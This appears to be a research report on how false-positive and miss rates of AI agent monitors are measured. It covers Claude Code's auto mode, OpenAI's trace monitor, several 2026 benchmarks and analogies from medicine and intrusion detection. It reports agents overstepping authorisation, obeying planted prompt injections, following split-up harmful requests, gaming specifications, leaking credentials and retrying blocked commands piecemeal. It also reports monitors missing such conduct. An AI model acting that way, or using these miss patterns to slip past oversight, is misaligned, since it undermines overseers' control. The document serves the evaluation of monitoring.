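The type of request mattered as much as its length. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 0.3% of short coding requests, 14.1% of short security questions and 19.7% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The rates for the two security sets, which are hard negatives, are rough because the published percentages are consistent with only 149 questions and 61 conversations. One more false alarm among the conversations would raise their rate by 1.6 percentage points.

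Agent sessions can also become very long, as files and command results accumulate in the trace. Testing on only short harmless traces could not have shown the difference between the two extreme probes. Still, these long prompts are a simplified substitute for agent work. Each contains one request and a large amount of orderly public code, without the failed commands, changes of plan and repeated tool calls of a working session.

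### Claude Code's monitor on real and ambiguous work

The monitor in Claude Code, which Anthropic calls auto mode, is the deployed agent monitor with the most published measurements. The agent can read files and edit those in the current project without the monitor checking. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to a fast filter that errs towards blocking, and whatever it flags goes to a slower stage that reasons before deciding.

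Anthropic found that the fast filter alone had an FPR of 8.5% on the 10,000 real tool calls from its employees. The slower stage brought this down to 0.4%, or about 40 calls. The complete monitor still caught most misbehaviour, missing 17% of the 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data outside the company.

The two miss rates concern different kinds of misbehaviour, so the difference between them doesn't measure the effect of using synthetic data. The rate for real cases is also imprecise because it is based on only about nine misses. If the cases were independent, the data would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic reports that in most of the misses it examined, the monitor had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action.

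*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an outside test from the following month, also examines consent. The researchers built AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests with clear goals but unclear limits. They involve deleting old code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and removing stored files. The wording varies in how explicit the instruction is, how many targets it could cover and whether it concerns a development system or a shared one. An agent carried out the requests in isolated containers with imitation command-line tools, and the researchers judged each of the 253 actions that changed something.

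The user had authorised 111 of those actions, and auto mode blocked 22 of them, an FPR of 19.8%. Auto mode did not evaluate 42 of the 111 because they were edits to project files. Among the 69 it did evaluate, the FPR was 31.9%.

Both this figure and Anthropic's 0.4% can be right, because an overall FPR is an average over kinds of work and depends on how common each kind is. Suppose auto mode blocks 19.8% of authorised actions on requests like those in AmPermBench and blocks no harmless actions on other work. Its overall FPR would be about 0.4% if such requests produced 2% of harmless actions, and about 2% if they produced 10%. Employees who mostly ask for code changes and tests could therefore see few false alarms from a monitor that often blocks authorised operations on shared systems.

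The FPR also varied within AmPermBench. Auto mode blocked 9.2% of authorised actions on low-impact systems, such as a development queue, and 34.8% on high-impact ones, such as a production queue. The benchmark has equal numbers of requests for each, but few companies' own work would be split so evenly.

The two tests differ in their labels as well as in their mix of harmless work. Ji and colleagues count an action as authorised if its target matches the ticket, owner and system in the request. By that rule, cancelling a job is harmless even if the user only remarked that "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". Anthropic's instructions to the monitor are stricter and treat anything the agent decides for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Some of the 22 blocks may therefore reflect this difference in policy, with the monitor working as Anthropic designed it.

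A language model, Claude Opus, labelled each action using the benchmark's rule. A person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44. Anthropic doesn't explain in its post how it confirmed that its 10,000 calls were harmless. If a few of the 40 blocked calls were real oversteps, the true false positive rate is below 0.4%.

The two teams also counted different things. Ji and colleagues left out actions that only read information, which a monitor has little reason to block. Anthropic describes its sample only as tool calls, so it may include many that the monitor never had to judge. In AmPermBench, when the monitor blocked a command to restart several services, the agent often tried restarting them one at a time, and each new block counted as another false alarm. Service restarts account for 13 of the 22 false alarms, so the errors are clustered.

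Finally, the versions may not match, because Anthropic can change the monitor at any time and the outside test describes it as of April 2026. Customers can also tell the monitor which repositories and services to trust, so two companies with the same version and the same work could have different FPRs.

The miss rates differ even more. Auto mode let through 70.3% of the unauthorised actions it evaluated in AmPermBench, compared with 17% of Anthropic's real cases. Ji and colleagues attribute this to the workload and don't criticise Anthropic's measurements. Their test deliberately puts permitted and forbidden targets side by side, and they warn against applying its rates to ordinary traffic. Anthropic's employees also aren't a representative sample of all users. Neither 0.4% nor 19.8% is therefore the monitor's general FPR.

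### Later tests of the same monitor

Two outside teams have since measured auto mode on other harmless tasks. In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) used simulated office work, such as paying bills, booking travel and sending messages. They gave the monitor 316 tool calls that the agent was entitled to make for its tasks. In each of three runs, the monitor refused between four and eight of them (1.3% to 2.5%). The agent completed 89.0% of its harmless tasks with auto mode on and 92.4% without it.

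Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, gave a coding agent 102 harmless tasks that each required it to run a tool in the project. Auto mode blocked the necessary command at least once in 3.9% of them. But the researchers had replaced auto mode's model with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, so this figure is for Anthropic's rules and instructions used with another company's model.

| Test | Harmless cases | Share blocked | Version tested |
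|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 10,000 tool calls by employees | 0.4% | March 2026, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Ji and colleagues | 111 authorised actions on ambiguous requests | 19.8% | April 2026 |
| Sharma and colleagues | 316 permitted calls in simulated office work | 1.3–2.5% | Running on Claude Sonnet 5 |
| Wu and colleagues | 102 harmless coding tasks | 3.9% of tasks | Running on GPT-5.6 Luna |

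The rates differ by a factor of about 50, but the harmless data may not explain the whole difference, because the detector version, the labels and the unit of counting also change from row to row. Nobody has published a controlled comparison, which would run one version on all four datasets with the same labelling rules.

Auto mode became the default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026. The announcement, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), contains several new measurements, nearly all of them about catching harmful actions. In one experiment, 1,053 paid testers approved an agent's commands by hand in a practice environment. Once per session, the experimenters replaced the text of an approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

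The experiment compares people with the monitor only on dangerous commands. A monitor that blocked everything would have scored 100%, so the result should be read alongside an FPR, but the announcement doesn't report a new one.

The human result also matters for anyone who wants to use logs as harmless data. If people approve most of the dangerous commands they are shown, approval is weak evidence that an action was safe. Treating every approved action as harmless would be convenient, because users approve 97% of the permission requests that Claude Code shows them, but it could mislabel dangerous actions. The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful than real users.

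Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to insert synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the monitor, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects, and the monitor's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The surrounding sessions were real, so this test is closer to deployment than a fully synthetic one. But Anthropic reports only the miss rate. Running both versions of the monitor on the same sessions without the attacks would have shown whether the improvement came with more false alarms.

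Another comparison uses sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session for harm and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 2.4% of auto mode sessions and 6.3% of sessions with manual approval. The mode may not explain this difference, because users chose the mode and may have used the two for different tasks. The percentages also don't measure the rate of harm in ordinary use, because every session had been flagged.

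The closest thing to a new false-alarm figure comes from a customer, the payroll company Gusto, where about 10% of sessions since mid-May included at least one block. This figure combines correct and mistaken blocks, so it can't establish that the monitor is useful or that it doesn't slow down legitimate work, although Anthropic presents it as evidence of both. If the FPR were still 0.4% per action and errors were independent, mistakes alone would cause a block in about 10% of sessions with 26 checked actions. If most of the blocks were correct, the FPR could be far lower.

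### Alert counts at OpenAI

OpenAI monitors its coding agents on a much larger scale. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) summarises the company's March 2026 disclosure. A monitor based on GPT-5.4 Thinking reviews each session, including the agent's private reasoning, within 30 minutes of it ending, and classifies anything suspicious by category and severity. Over five months it reviewed tens of millions of traces. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them deliberate tests by OpenAI's staff, and no real conversation reached the highest level.

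We can't calculate an FPR from the disclosure because it doesn't give the number of harmless traces that the monitor flagged. Some of the 1,000 alerts concerned real misbehaviour, and some concerned tests that the monitor was right to flag. The summary doesn't give the number of alerts that reviewers judged to be mistakes, or the number below moderate severity, where most false alarms might be.

The counts set a rough ceiling on the FPR at moderate severity. If there were 20 million traces and each conversation counts as one trace, 1,000 alerts come to 0.005%, and the FPR could not have been much higher than that even if every alert was wrong. This is about one eightieth of Anthropic's 0.4%, but the two can't be compared directly. Anthropic's figure is per action and OpenAI's is per session, and the companies set different thresholds for an alert. OpenAI's monitor also runs after the event,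 so it can ignore minor oversteps that Anthropic's is meant to stop.

A low alert rate is useful only if the monitor also catches misbehaviour. OpenAI reports that the monitor flagged every case employees had reported, along with others they had not. But employees can report only what they notice, so those cases may be easier to detect than the rest. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure how much misbehaviour the monitor misses in real traffic.

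## How agent benchmarks make their harmless traces

The tests of Claude Code's monitor gave false-positive rates between 0.4% and 19.8%, partly because each team chose different harmless actions. Most monitors have a published false-positive rate from only one testbed, so the rate depends on where that testbed's builders got their harmless traces and which ones they discarded. Several testbeds from 2026 are documented in enough detail to estimate how these choices affect the scores.

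### One model writes the whole session

In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) built about 6,200 traces around two kinds of attack. In a decomposition attack, the user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look innocent. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants an instruction in something the agent reads, such as an email.

The benign class for decomposition attacks has 583 traces. Each starts from an earlier dataset's list of user requests for an ordinary multi-step task. Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, wrote everything else: the agent's messages, its calls to a fixed list of 25 tools, and the results of those calls. Gemma also wrote the misbehaving traces, with the same tools. Benign traces average 27.6 messages and misbehaving ones average 30.4.

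Gemma generates both classes, so its style doesn't reveal which class a trace belongs to, but the benign traces vary little. In nearly every step, the agent announces what it will do, calls a tool, gets a result and moves on to the next request. The users never react to the agent's replies or results, because their requests come from the earlier dataset and were fixed before any agent replied.

Gemma also had access to the overall goal while it wrote, so it might have described tool results differently when the goal was harmful. To check, Pramod and colleagues regenerated 50 misbehaving traces without giving Gemma the goal. Their monitor flagged 42 of the originals and 40 of the new versions, so access to the goal probably made little difference. The check did not test variety, since the benign traces stayed the same.

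The researchers compared monitors that differ mainly in what they judge. An "action" monitor rates the agent's latest action given the conversation so far, and an "intent" monitor rates the purpose of the whole conversation. With Gemma as the monitor, the action monitor had an AUROC of 0.95 on decomposition attacks and the intent monitor had 0.96.

Many harmless traces still got high scores, even though those figures look strong. The action monitor needed a threshold of 8.2 out of 10 to keep its FPR within 10%. At an FPR limit of 2%, five of the six main combinations of monitor and attack type had no usable threshold on Gemma. This happens when too many harmless traces have the highest possible score, since no threshold can then separate them from attacks.

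The benchmark sets aside 58 of its 583 benign traces for calibration. When the researchers used these to set thresholds for a 10% false positive rate, the action monitor on Gemma flagged 13.0% of the other 525, and a different monitor on Qwen3.6 flagged 1.3%. All the traces came from the same generator, so the differences from the 10% target come from the small calibration sample and tied scores. A change in the harmless data would add further error.

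In a harder version of the attacks, the builders mixed innocent requests in among the harmful ones, which raised the average length of misbehaving traces to 42.1 messages, but they didn't lengthen the benign traces to match. A trace's score is the highest score among its messages, so adding messages can raise it, as happened with one of the Gemini probes. If each innocuous message had a 1% chance of a high score, a 28-message trace would have about a 25% chance of containing at least one high-scoring message, and a 42-message trace about 34%. On Gemma, the AUROC changed by at most 0.012 between the two versions, so either the extra length helped the monitors little or the harder attacks offset its effect.

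### A benign class made of refusals

To make their prompt injection traces, Pramod and colleagues started from recorded runs of AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which agents handle email, banking, travel and workplace chat. They kept each run up to the point where the agent reads the planted instruction and had Gemma write the rest. The agent obeys the instruction in the misbehaving traces, while in all 947 benign traces it refuses and finishes the user's task.

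Every benign trace therefore contains an attack. This helps because the "INFORMATION" tag, whose wording changed Claude Haiku 4.5's decisions in Demirkiran and Ernstberger's experiment, appears in both classes, so a monitor can't use it to tell them apart. But attack-free sessions, which make up nearly all real traffic, are missing.

On this benign class, the intent monitor's AUROC was 0.52, close to chance, and it gave 63% of the benign traces the highest possible score. It reacted to the planted instruction whether or not the agent obeyed it. Its FPR could be far lower on ordinary traffic, where few sessions contain such an instruction. A security team that also wanted to know about failed attacks would count many of these alarms as correct.

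The action monitor had an AUROC of 0.99, and a threshold of 1.2 kept its FPR within 10%. Each score is the average of five whole-number ratings from 1 to 10, so any score below 1.2 is exactly 1. At least 90% of the benign traces therefore got the lowest possible rating on every message the monitor judged. The classes differed sharply because the agent declined the instruction in the benign traces and announced that it would follow it in the misbehaving ones. The builders ensured this by accepting a misbehaving trace only if the agent named the planted target or said that it was following the instruction. An agent that gave no such sign would probably be harder to catch.

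The thresholds of 1.2 and 8.2 are for the same monitor running on the same model, but a company would normally have to pick a single threshold without knowing which attack to expect. At 1.2, the monitor would flag more than 10% of the harmless decomposition traces, probably far more, while at 8.2 it would miss every hijacked agent that scored lower. Neither AUROC reflects this conflict, because the benchmark tests each attack against its own benign class.

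The 947 traces are also not fully independent. AgentDojo has only 97 user tasks, so each task appears about ten times on average, with different planted instructions.

In the benign class for decomposition attacks, by contrast, users ask for ordinary things, so the agent has little reason to refuse. Pramod and colleagues therefore built a separate set of 1,644 refusals by copying misbehaving traces up to a chosen point and having the agent decline to continue. When the agent declined at the first harmful step, the action monitors flagged between 28% and 48% of the traces on most models, at thresholds meant to flag no more than 10% of ordinary benign traces. Nearly all these flags fell on the preparatory steps before the refusal. The intent monitor flagged between 82% and 99% of the traces on nine of the ten models, and on most of them it rated the refusal itself between 8.0 and 9.3 out of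 10.

The builders count these as false alarms because the agent never did the harmful thing, though they acknowledge that the user's request gives a monitor some grounds for suspicion. A company looking for malicious users would disagree with the label. A false positive rate on such traces is hard to interpret unless the builders specify whether "benign" describes the agent's behaviour or everything in the session.

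### Matching the model and the tasks

MonitoringBench is a collection of 2,644 traces in which coding agents carried out attacks. A 2026 supplement adds 550 benign traces so that researchers can measure false alarms and set thresholds. Claude Opus 4.5 produced these while completing 116 tasks on a command line. The supplement pairs them with 550 of the attacks. Because the same model produced both classes and each task appears equally often in each, neither the model's style nor the subject of the task should reveal whether a trace is an attack.

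The matching still left one difference that perfectly separated the benign traces from the attacks. Each call to the command-line tool has a parameter for the command to run. This parameter was named "command" in all 9,718 calls in the benign traces and "cmd" in every call in the attacks. The choice of name doesn't affect the output. A classifier that used only the name would have had an AUROC of 1 on this testbed and no ability to detect misbehaviour elsewhere.

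The builders noticed the difference and changed "command" to "cmd" in the benign traces. The supplement is meant for training monitors as well as testing them, and a monitor trained on the traces could have learned the difference immediately if the builders had missed it.

Another difference was that every benign trace ended with a call that submits the work, while only 78% of the attacks did. Any trace without the call was therefore certain to be an attack, so the builders removed the call from all the traces.

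The benign traces still have fewer steps than the attacks (24.4 compared with 27.8 on average) but contain more text. This is partly because the benign agent used a text editor more often, which returns long results, and partly because MonitoringBench's builders had edited the attacks to remove redundant checks, which makes the benign agent look unusually thorough by comparison. Adding steps to the benign traces would have closed the gap in steps but widened the gap in text, so the supplement's builders left both. Neither difference cleanly separates benign traces from attacks, but a trained classifier can combine weak clues, as the crude classifier in *AgentDrift* did with six summary numbers.

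Six language models served as monitors on the finished set. Their FPRs were:

| Monitor | Share of benign traces flagged |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.1% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 7.6% |
| Qwen3.6 Flash | 11.8% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 20.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.5% |

The harmless data were essentially the same in every row, so the thirteenfold range in the rates comes from differences between the monitors. But one agent in one scaffold produced all the traces, so any of these rates could change with an agent that works differently.

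### Screening out suspicious traces

In the supplement, "benign" originally meant only that nobody had told the agent to attack, but an agent can still do something dangerous by mistake. The builders worried that a good monitor would be marked down for flagging a real problem in a trace labelled benign. To reduce this label noise, they had GPT-5.6 Sol rate how suspicious each of the 550 traces was, using MonitoringBench's monitoring prompt and descriptions of its four types of attack, and replaced every trace that scored 7 or more out of 10.

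In nine of these 12 cases, the agent had read a sensitive credential and included it in its work, sometimes when the task didn't need it. In the other three, it had installed software from unauthorised addresses. Some of this resembles what Anthropic counts as overstepping, so the builders had good reason to doubt the benign label.

The replacement also lowers the measured FPR. Kimi K3 raised 13 false alarms on the 547 benign traces for which it has a result. If the 12 discarded traces were put back and it flagged them all, its FPR would rise from 2.4% to about 4.5% (25 of 559). The screening removed only 2% of the traces, but these were the ones most likely to set off a monitor, and a few such traces make a larger relative difference when a monitor's FPR is low.

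A screening model does much the same job as the monitors under test. If it wrongly flags a harmless trace as suspicious, the trace is removed and can't be used to catch other monitors making the same mistake. Storf and colleagues recognise a version of this problem in their own data, and warn that a filter and a monitor that look for the same signs will probably miss the same things. They give the filter information that the monitor lacks, such as the agent's secret assignment. This works well for misbehaving traces, where the filter can check whether the agent carried out the assignment. A harmless trace has no such assignment, so a filter checking it for misbehaviour has to make the same judgement as the monitor.

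They still screened their synthetic benign traces strictly. In STRIDE, one of their two methods for generating traces, a language model checked that the agent had completed the task and had not tested boundaries, searched for credentials, made unauthorised changes or invented confirmations. They kept only traces with perfect scores. Traces with the minor breakdowns that Tang and colleagues found in real sessions would often fail this check.

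For their final test set, by contrast, Storf and colleagues did not check the agents' conduct in the benign sandbox runs, so the set keeps the awkward cases but also any real oversteps. If 2% of its 3,750 benign runs contained behaviour like that of the 12 discarded traces, about 75 runs would arguably be mislabelled, and a monitor that flagged only those would appear to have an FPR of 2%.

Neither policy gives an accurate FPR. A builder could instead separate the doubtful traces, have people label them, and report the FPR with and without them.

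Technical limits can also exclude harmless traces. When Storf and colleagues tested the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 as a monitor, they dropped traces longer than 24,000 tokens. This removed at most 5% of the traces in four of the five environments but 45% in the fifth, including 332 benign ones. The FPR measured on the remaining, shorter traces may therefore be too low.

### Pairing harmless and misbehaving answers

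AutoMonitor-Bench, the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, contains 1,505 pairs of harmless and misbehaving responses. The harmless responses come from a different source in each of the benchmark's three categories. The last column of the table gives the range of FPRs for four monitors asked for a simple yes or no (GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-14B).

| Category | Harmless half of the pair | FPR |
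|---|---|---|
| Safety and permission violations | The answer that human raters preferred, or the secure version of a program | 29–52% |
| Sycophancy and bias (giving a wrong answer because of a hint) | The same model's correct answer without the hint | 14–25% |
| Specification gaming (satisfying a flawed measure of success instead of doing the task) | A response that does the task properly despite a cue that encourages gaming | 47–65% |

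The false positive rate is highest in the gaming category, where the harmless responses come from the most tempting situations. There, the model faced the same cue as its misbehaving counterpart and did not act on it. In the sycophancy category, the harmless responses come from prompts with no hint, so they include no cases in which a model considers a hint and rejects it. Such cases might look suspicious to a monitor. The categories also involve different kinds of misbehaviour, so the way the pairs were made may explain only part of the difference in false positive rates.

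Some of the alarms counted as false in the safety category may be correct, because its question-and-answer pairs come from human ratings of two replies to a harmful request, and the preferred reply could still be partly harmful. The builders removed replies of fewer than ten tokens to exclude trivial refusals, which would have been among the easiest harmless cases.

Yang and colleagues kept only pairs with a clear contrast, a choice they describe as putting "verifiability over distributional naturalness". For specification gaming, two reviewers had to agree that the model had pursued apparent success at the expense of the real task. This selection makes the labels more reliable but leaves out ambiguous cases, such as a shortcut that one developer would welcome and another would reject.

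Across 22 monitors, miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%, and monitors that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (a correlation of −0.54). Changing the prompt produced a similar trade-off. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to quote evidence for its verdict, it missed 7% of misbehaviour instead of 15%, but its overall FPR rose from 36% to 58%. The four monitors in the table had overall FPRs between 29% and 58%, depending on the prompt. These rates are too high for a company to run a monitor, but they are poor predictors of FPRs in deployment because many of the responses are single answers.

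The FPR of a trained monitor also depended heavily on which harmless responses it was tested on. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B as a monitor on secure and insecure programs. Its FPR was 2.9% on new secure programs, 26.0% on harmless answers to questions in the same safety category, and 0.2% on harmless answers in the gaming category. A test on programs alone would have greatly underestimated the FPR on the safety questions and greatly overestimated it in the gaming category.

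### Revising synthetic traces until they look real

STRIDE uses repeated criticism to make synthetic traces more convincing. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a whole session at once, including the tool results. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as a discriminator, judges whether the session came from a real sandbox, lists its evidence and scores the realism out of 10. If the score is below 7, Gemini rewrites the session in response to this feedback. Most traces pass within three or four rounds.

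Storf and colleagues used STRIDE to make 500 benign traces and 500 misbehaving ones, drawing on 77 settings and 376 user tasks. The topics, which range from debugging a neural network to operating a brain-computer interface, are far more varied than in most sandbox tests. But the sessions are short, with a median of 12 turns and about 4,500 tokens.

The discriminator also reviews only one trace at a time, so it can flag an implausible error message but can't detect that 500 plausible sessions all go unusually smoothly. It can also misjudge realism. In early versions, it rated the misbehaviour itself as unrealistic, and the rewrites removed the misbehaviour until the team instructed both models to leave it in. A similar bias could make benign traces more typical with each round, although the researchers don't report testing for this.

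Their other generator, Gloom, uses a second model to simulate the computer. Gloom can instruct a benign agent to work clumsily or make accidental errors, which produces harmless traces that resemble misbehaviour.

The researchers used each set to choose monitor prompts, then tested the chosen monitors on the 7,500 sandbox traces. On their partial version of AUROC, which gives 0.1 for random scoring and 1 for perfect separation, the monitor chosen with STRIDE scored 0.866 and the one chosen with Gloom scored 0.853. A monitor chosen using 1,000 other sandbox traces scored 0.81, so the synthetic traces were at least as useful in this experiment. Tuning the prompts further on synthetic traces usually didn't improve sandbox results and sometimes worsened them, because the prompts adapted to quirks of the synthetic data.

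This is good evidence that synthetic traces can help rank monitors. It is much weaker evidence about false alarms, because the measure uses no threshold from the synthetic data. A monitor could separate the classes well on both synthetic and sandbox traces and still flag several times the intended share of harmless sandbox runs. Jailbreak detectors calibrated on Dolly overflagged real users' prompts in this way. Averages across environments can also mislead. With its best prompt, Kimi K2.6 scored 0.993 in one environment and 0.749 in another.

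### Harmless activity with a known cause

Designers can also improve a synthetic benign class by deliberately adding look-alikes, which are harmless events that resemble misbehaviour. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, does this for security logs, which record the activity of people and machines rather than AI agents. The simulated company has 200 employees, 35 log sources and about 415,000 events a day, and is modelled on Google's published descriptions of its infrastructure. Its harmless events include emergency incident responses, product launches, nightly backups and new software. Each look-alike is labelled, so the cause of every false alarm is known.

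With such labels, a builder can calculate the FPR for each kind of harmless work. In a simulator, though, the overall FPR still depends on the mix of kinds the builder chooses.

Canale compared the simulated population with real and public reference data using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when every member of a population has the same value. The coefficient was 0.05 for the simulated population and between 0.25 and 0.70 for the references, so the simulated employees were far too alike. A second simulation with more varied people left the ranking of the detection systems unchanged. This supports the comparisons between systems but doesn't establish that their false-alarm rates were right.

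An audit for giveaways measured how well separate parts of the data could distinguish attacks from harmless events. Identifiers such as names had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance. The records' content scored 0.72, their format 0.61 and their timing 0.63, so format and timing still gave away a little. Scoring the parts separately is more informative than a single score because it points to what the builder should fix.

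A related experiment with real files shows how much a missing kind of harmless case can matter. Canale trained a malware detector that reads a program's raw bytes. Used as a first filter, it sent 0.09% of harmless programs built with familiar software tools for closer inspection, but 29.9% of those built with a set of tools missing from its training data. The training data wasn't varied enough, even though the programs were real. A detector that used structural features of the files did much better, with an AUROC of 0.9996 on the unfamiliar programs.

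The simulated results also transferred poorly to real logs. One complete system, with a language model reviewing the alerts, caught 61% of simulated attacks at 5.8 false alarms a day. On real authentication logs from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Canale's detectors found almost no attacks when limited to ten false alarms a day. The real logs came from a single source and lacked the linked identity records that the simulator provides, so the simulator's unrealistic harmless activity may explain only part of the drop.

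### The benign classes compared

None of these testbeds takes its benign class from people using a deployed agent for their own work. The closest are the sandbox runs.

| Testbed | Source of benign class | Variety | Matching with misbehaving class | Filtering of benign class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pramod and colleagues, decomposition | Gemma 4 writes the agent and the tool results | 583 traces, 25 tools, user requests fixed in advance | Same generator and tools; similar length except in the harder version | Checks for completeness and coherence |
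| Pramod and colleagues, injection | Recorded agent runs, continued by Gemma 4 | 947 traces from at most 97 user tasks | Same tasks and planted instructions | Only refusals count as benign |
| MonitoringBench supplement | Claude Opus 4.5 working at a command line | 550 traces, 116 tasks, one agent | Same model, tasks and task frequencies; parameter name edited | 12 suspicious traces replaced |
| Yang and colleagues | Human-rated answers, existing program pairs and model responses | 1,505 responses in three categories | Same underlying request or problem | Only clear contrasts kept |
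| Storf and colleagues, STRIDE | Gemini 2.5 Pro writes whole sessions | 500 traces, 77 settings | Same generator and settings | Realism of at least 7 out of 10; perfect marks for conduct |
| Storf and colleagues, sandbox test | Three models working in sandboxes | 3,750 traces, five environments | Same models and environments | No check on conduct |
| Canale | Simulated company logs | 35 log sources; employees too alike by default | Same simulated company | Look-alikes kept and labelled |

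## What diagnostic medicine and intrusion detection found earlier

Medical and computer security researchers had the same problem with harmless cases long before anyone built an agent monitor, and both groups measured its effects. The medical researchers compared studies that had evaluated the same diagnostic tests on different kinds of patients. The security researchers added real network traffic to a synthetic benchmark and counted how many detections remained.

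### The spectrum effect

Medical papers call a test's true-positive rate its sensitivity, and 1 minus its false-positive rate its specificity. Both can depend on which people take part in a study. In 1978, Ransohoff and Feinstein warned that a test may look more accurate than it is unless the study includes a broad enough range of people with and without the disease. This problem became known as the spectrum effect, or spectrum bias.

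Suppose researchers test a blood marker for bowel cancer by comparing patients who have advanced cancer with healthy young volunteers, and the marker separates the two groups almost perfectly. Doctors then use the test on people who come to a clinic with pain or bleeding. Some have small tumours that barely raise the marker, so sensitivity falls. Others have an inflamed bowel, which also raises the marker, so specificity falls. Both were higher in the study because it left out the people who are hard to classify.

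Ransohoff and Feinstein's examples included carcinoembryonic antigen, a blood marker for cancer that at first seemed promising and then disappointed. They also warned that a test can look more accurate than it is if the people who interpret it and the people who establish the true diagnosis don't work independently. Screening the MonitoringBench supplement's benign traces with a language model created a similar risk.

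In a monitor's testbed, short, successful bug fixes are like the healthy volunteers, and authorised security work is like the patients with inflamed bowels. Blatant attacks are like advanced cancers, so a testbed that relies on them can also exaggerate the TPR.

### How much the choice of patients matters

To compare studies, medical researchers often combine sensitivity and specificity into the diagnostic odds ratio:

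DOR = [sensitivity / (1 − sensitivity)] × [specificity / (1 − specificity)].

The diagnostic odds ratio (DOR) is the odds of a positive result among the sick divided by the odds among the well. A useless test has a DOR of 1. A monitor with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 1% has a DOR of 4 × 99, or 396. *Conditional Relative Odds Ratio and Comparison of Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests* (Suzuki, 2006) recommends odds ratios for comparing tests because, unlike the other measures it reviews, they don't depend on how common the disease is.

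Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, examined 184 studies of 218 tests, drawn from published meta-analyses. They used a regression to estimate the relative diagnostic odds ratio (RDOR), which is the diagnostic odds ratio in studies with a design flaw divided by the ratio in studies without it. An RDOR above 1 means the flaw makes tests look better. Studies with unrepresentative patients tended to overestimate accuracy.

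A follow-up in 2006 covered 487 other studies from 31 meta-analyses. The researchers compared studies of the same test, adjusted for the threshold and for other design flaws, and averaged the effect of each flaw over all the tests. Studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls had an RDOR of 4.9, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37.3 because only five studies in two meta-analyses used this design. The design greatly exaggerated the accuracy of a test for a type of bacterial infection but had a much smaller effect for a questionnaire about alcohol abuse.

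The median DOR in the 2006 analysis was 30. If a test's sensitivity and specificity are equal, a DOR of 30 means that each is about 85%. An RDOR of 4.9 would raise the measured DOR to 147, which could come about in several ways:

| Patients in the study | DOR | Sensitivity | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative patients | 30 | 84.6% | 15.4% |
| Severe cases and healthy controls, both rates improve equally | 147 | 92.4% | 7.6% |
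| Severe cases and healthy controls, only the FPR improves | 147 | 84.6% | 3.6% |

The uncertainty is just as large when expressed as sensitivity and specificity. If a test's true sensitivity and specificity were both 85%, both would appear to be 81% at one end of the confidence interval and 97% at the other.

When the FPR is low and the TPR stays the same, the RDOR is close to the factor by which a study understates the FPR. If an RDOR of 4.9 applied to the monitor with a TPR of 80% and a measured FPR of 1%, its FPR on representative work would be 4.7%. The medical figure gives a rough idea of how large the effect can be, but it can't be used to correct a monitor's score.

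The RDOR can also miss a bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, a review of such biases, notes that the RDOR stays close to 1 if a flaw changes sensitivity and specificity in opposite directions. A testbed with unusually easy harmless traces and unusually subtle attacks could therefore give an accurate DOR and still greatly understate the number of false alarms.

Other ways of choosing patients had smaller but more precisely estimated effects in the 2006 analysis. Studies that didn't enrol patients consecutively, as they arrived, had an RDOR of 1.5 (interval 1.0 to 2.1). The researchers suggest that early studies may have left out complex patients. The builders of some monitor testbeds similarly discard benign traces that look suspicious.

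Selection can also make a test look worse. When studies chose patients because a doctor had referred them for the test, rather than because of their symptoms, the RDOR was 0.5 (interval 0.3 to 0.9), possibly because doctors don't refer people who are obviously ill or obviously well, which leaves the uncertain cases. The deliberately ambiguous requests in AmPermBench are a similar selection.

Sometimes the choice of controls makes little visible difference. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* (2026) is a meta-analysis of nine studies, four of which included controls not suspected of having the disease. Excluding those four did not materially change the overall accuracy, and left an estimated sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 99%. But the interval for the diagnostic odds ratio in the remaining five studies ran from 69 to 1,130, which is too wide to rule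 out that such controls had inflated the ratio severalfold.

### The DARPA evaluations

Intrusion detection systems look for attacks in network traffic or computer logs. In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory compared such systems for DARPA, the US military's research agency. Real traffic contains private emails and passwords, so the laboratory synthesised both the attacks and the harmless background.

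The laboratory's staff wrote a model of users' behaviour, ran it on a small network and recorded the traffic. They based the mix of protocols and the hourly volume on a real Air Force base, generated emails from statistics about pairs of English words, and deliberately added errors. *Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* (Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, 2000) describes the 1999 test, which contained more than 200 attacks of 58 types. Eight organisations submitted 18 systems. The best four caught between 40% and 55% of the attacks they were designed to detect, with at most ten false alarms a day.

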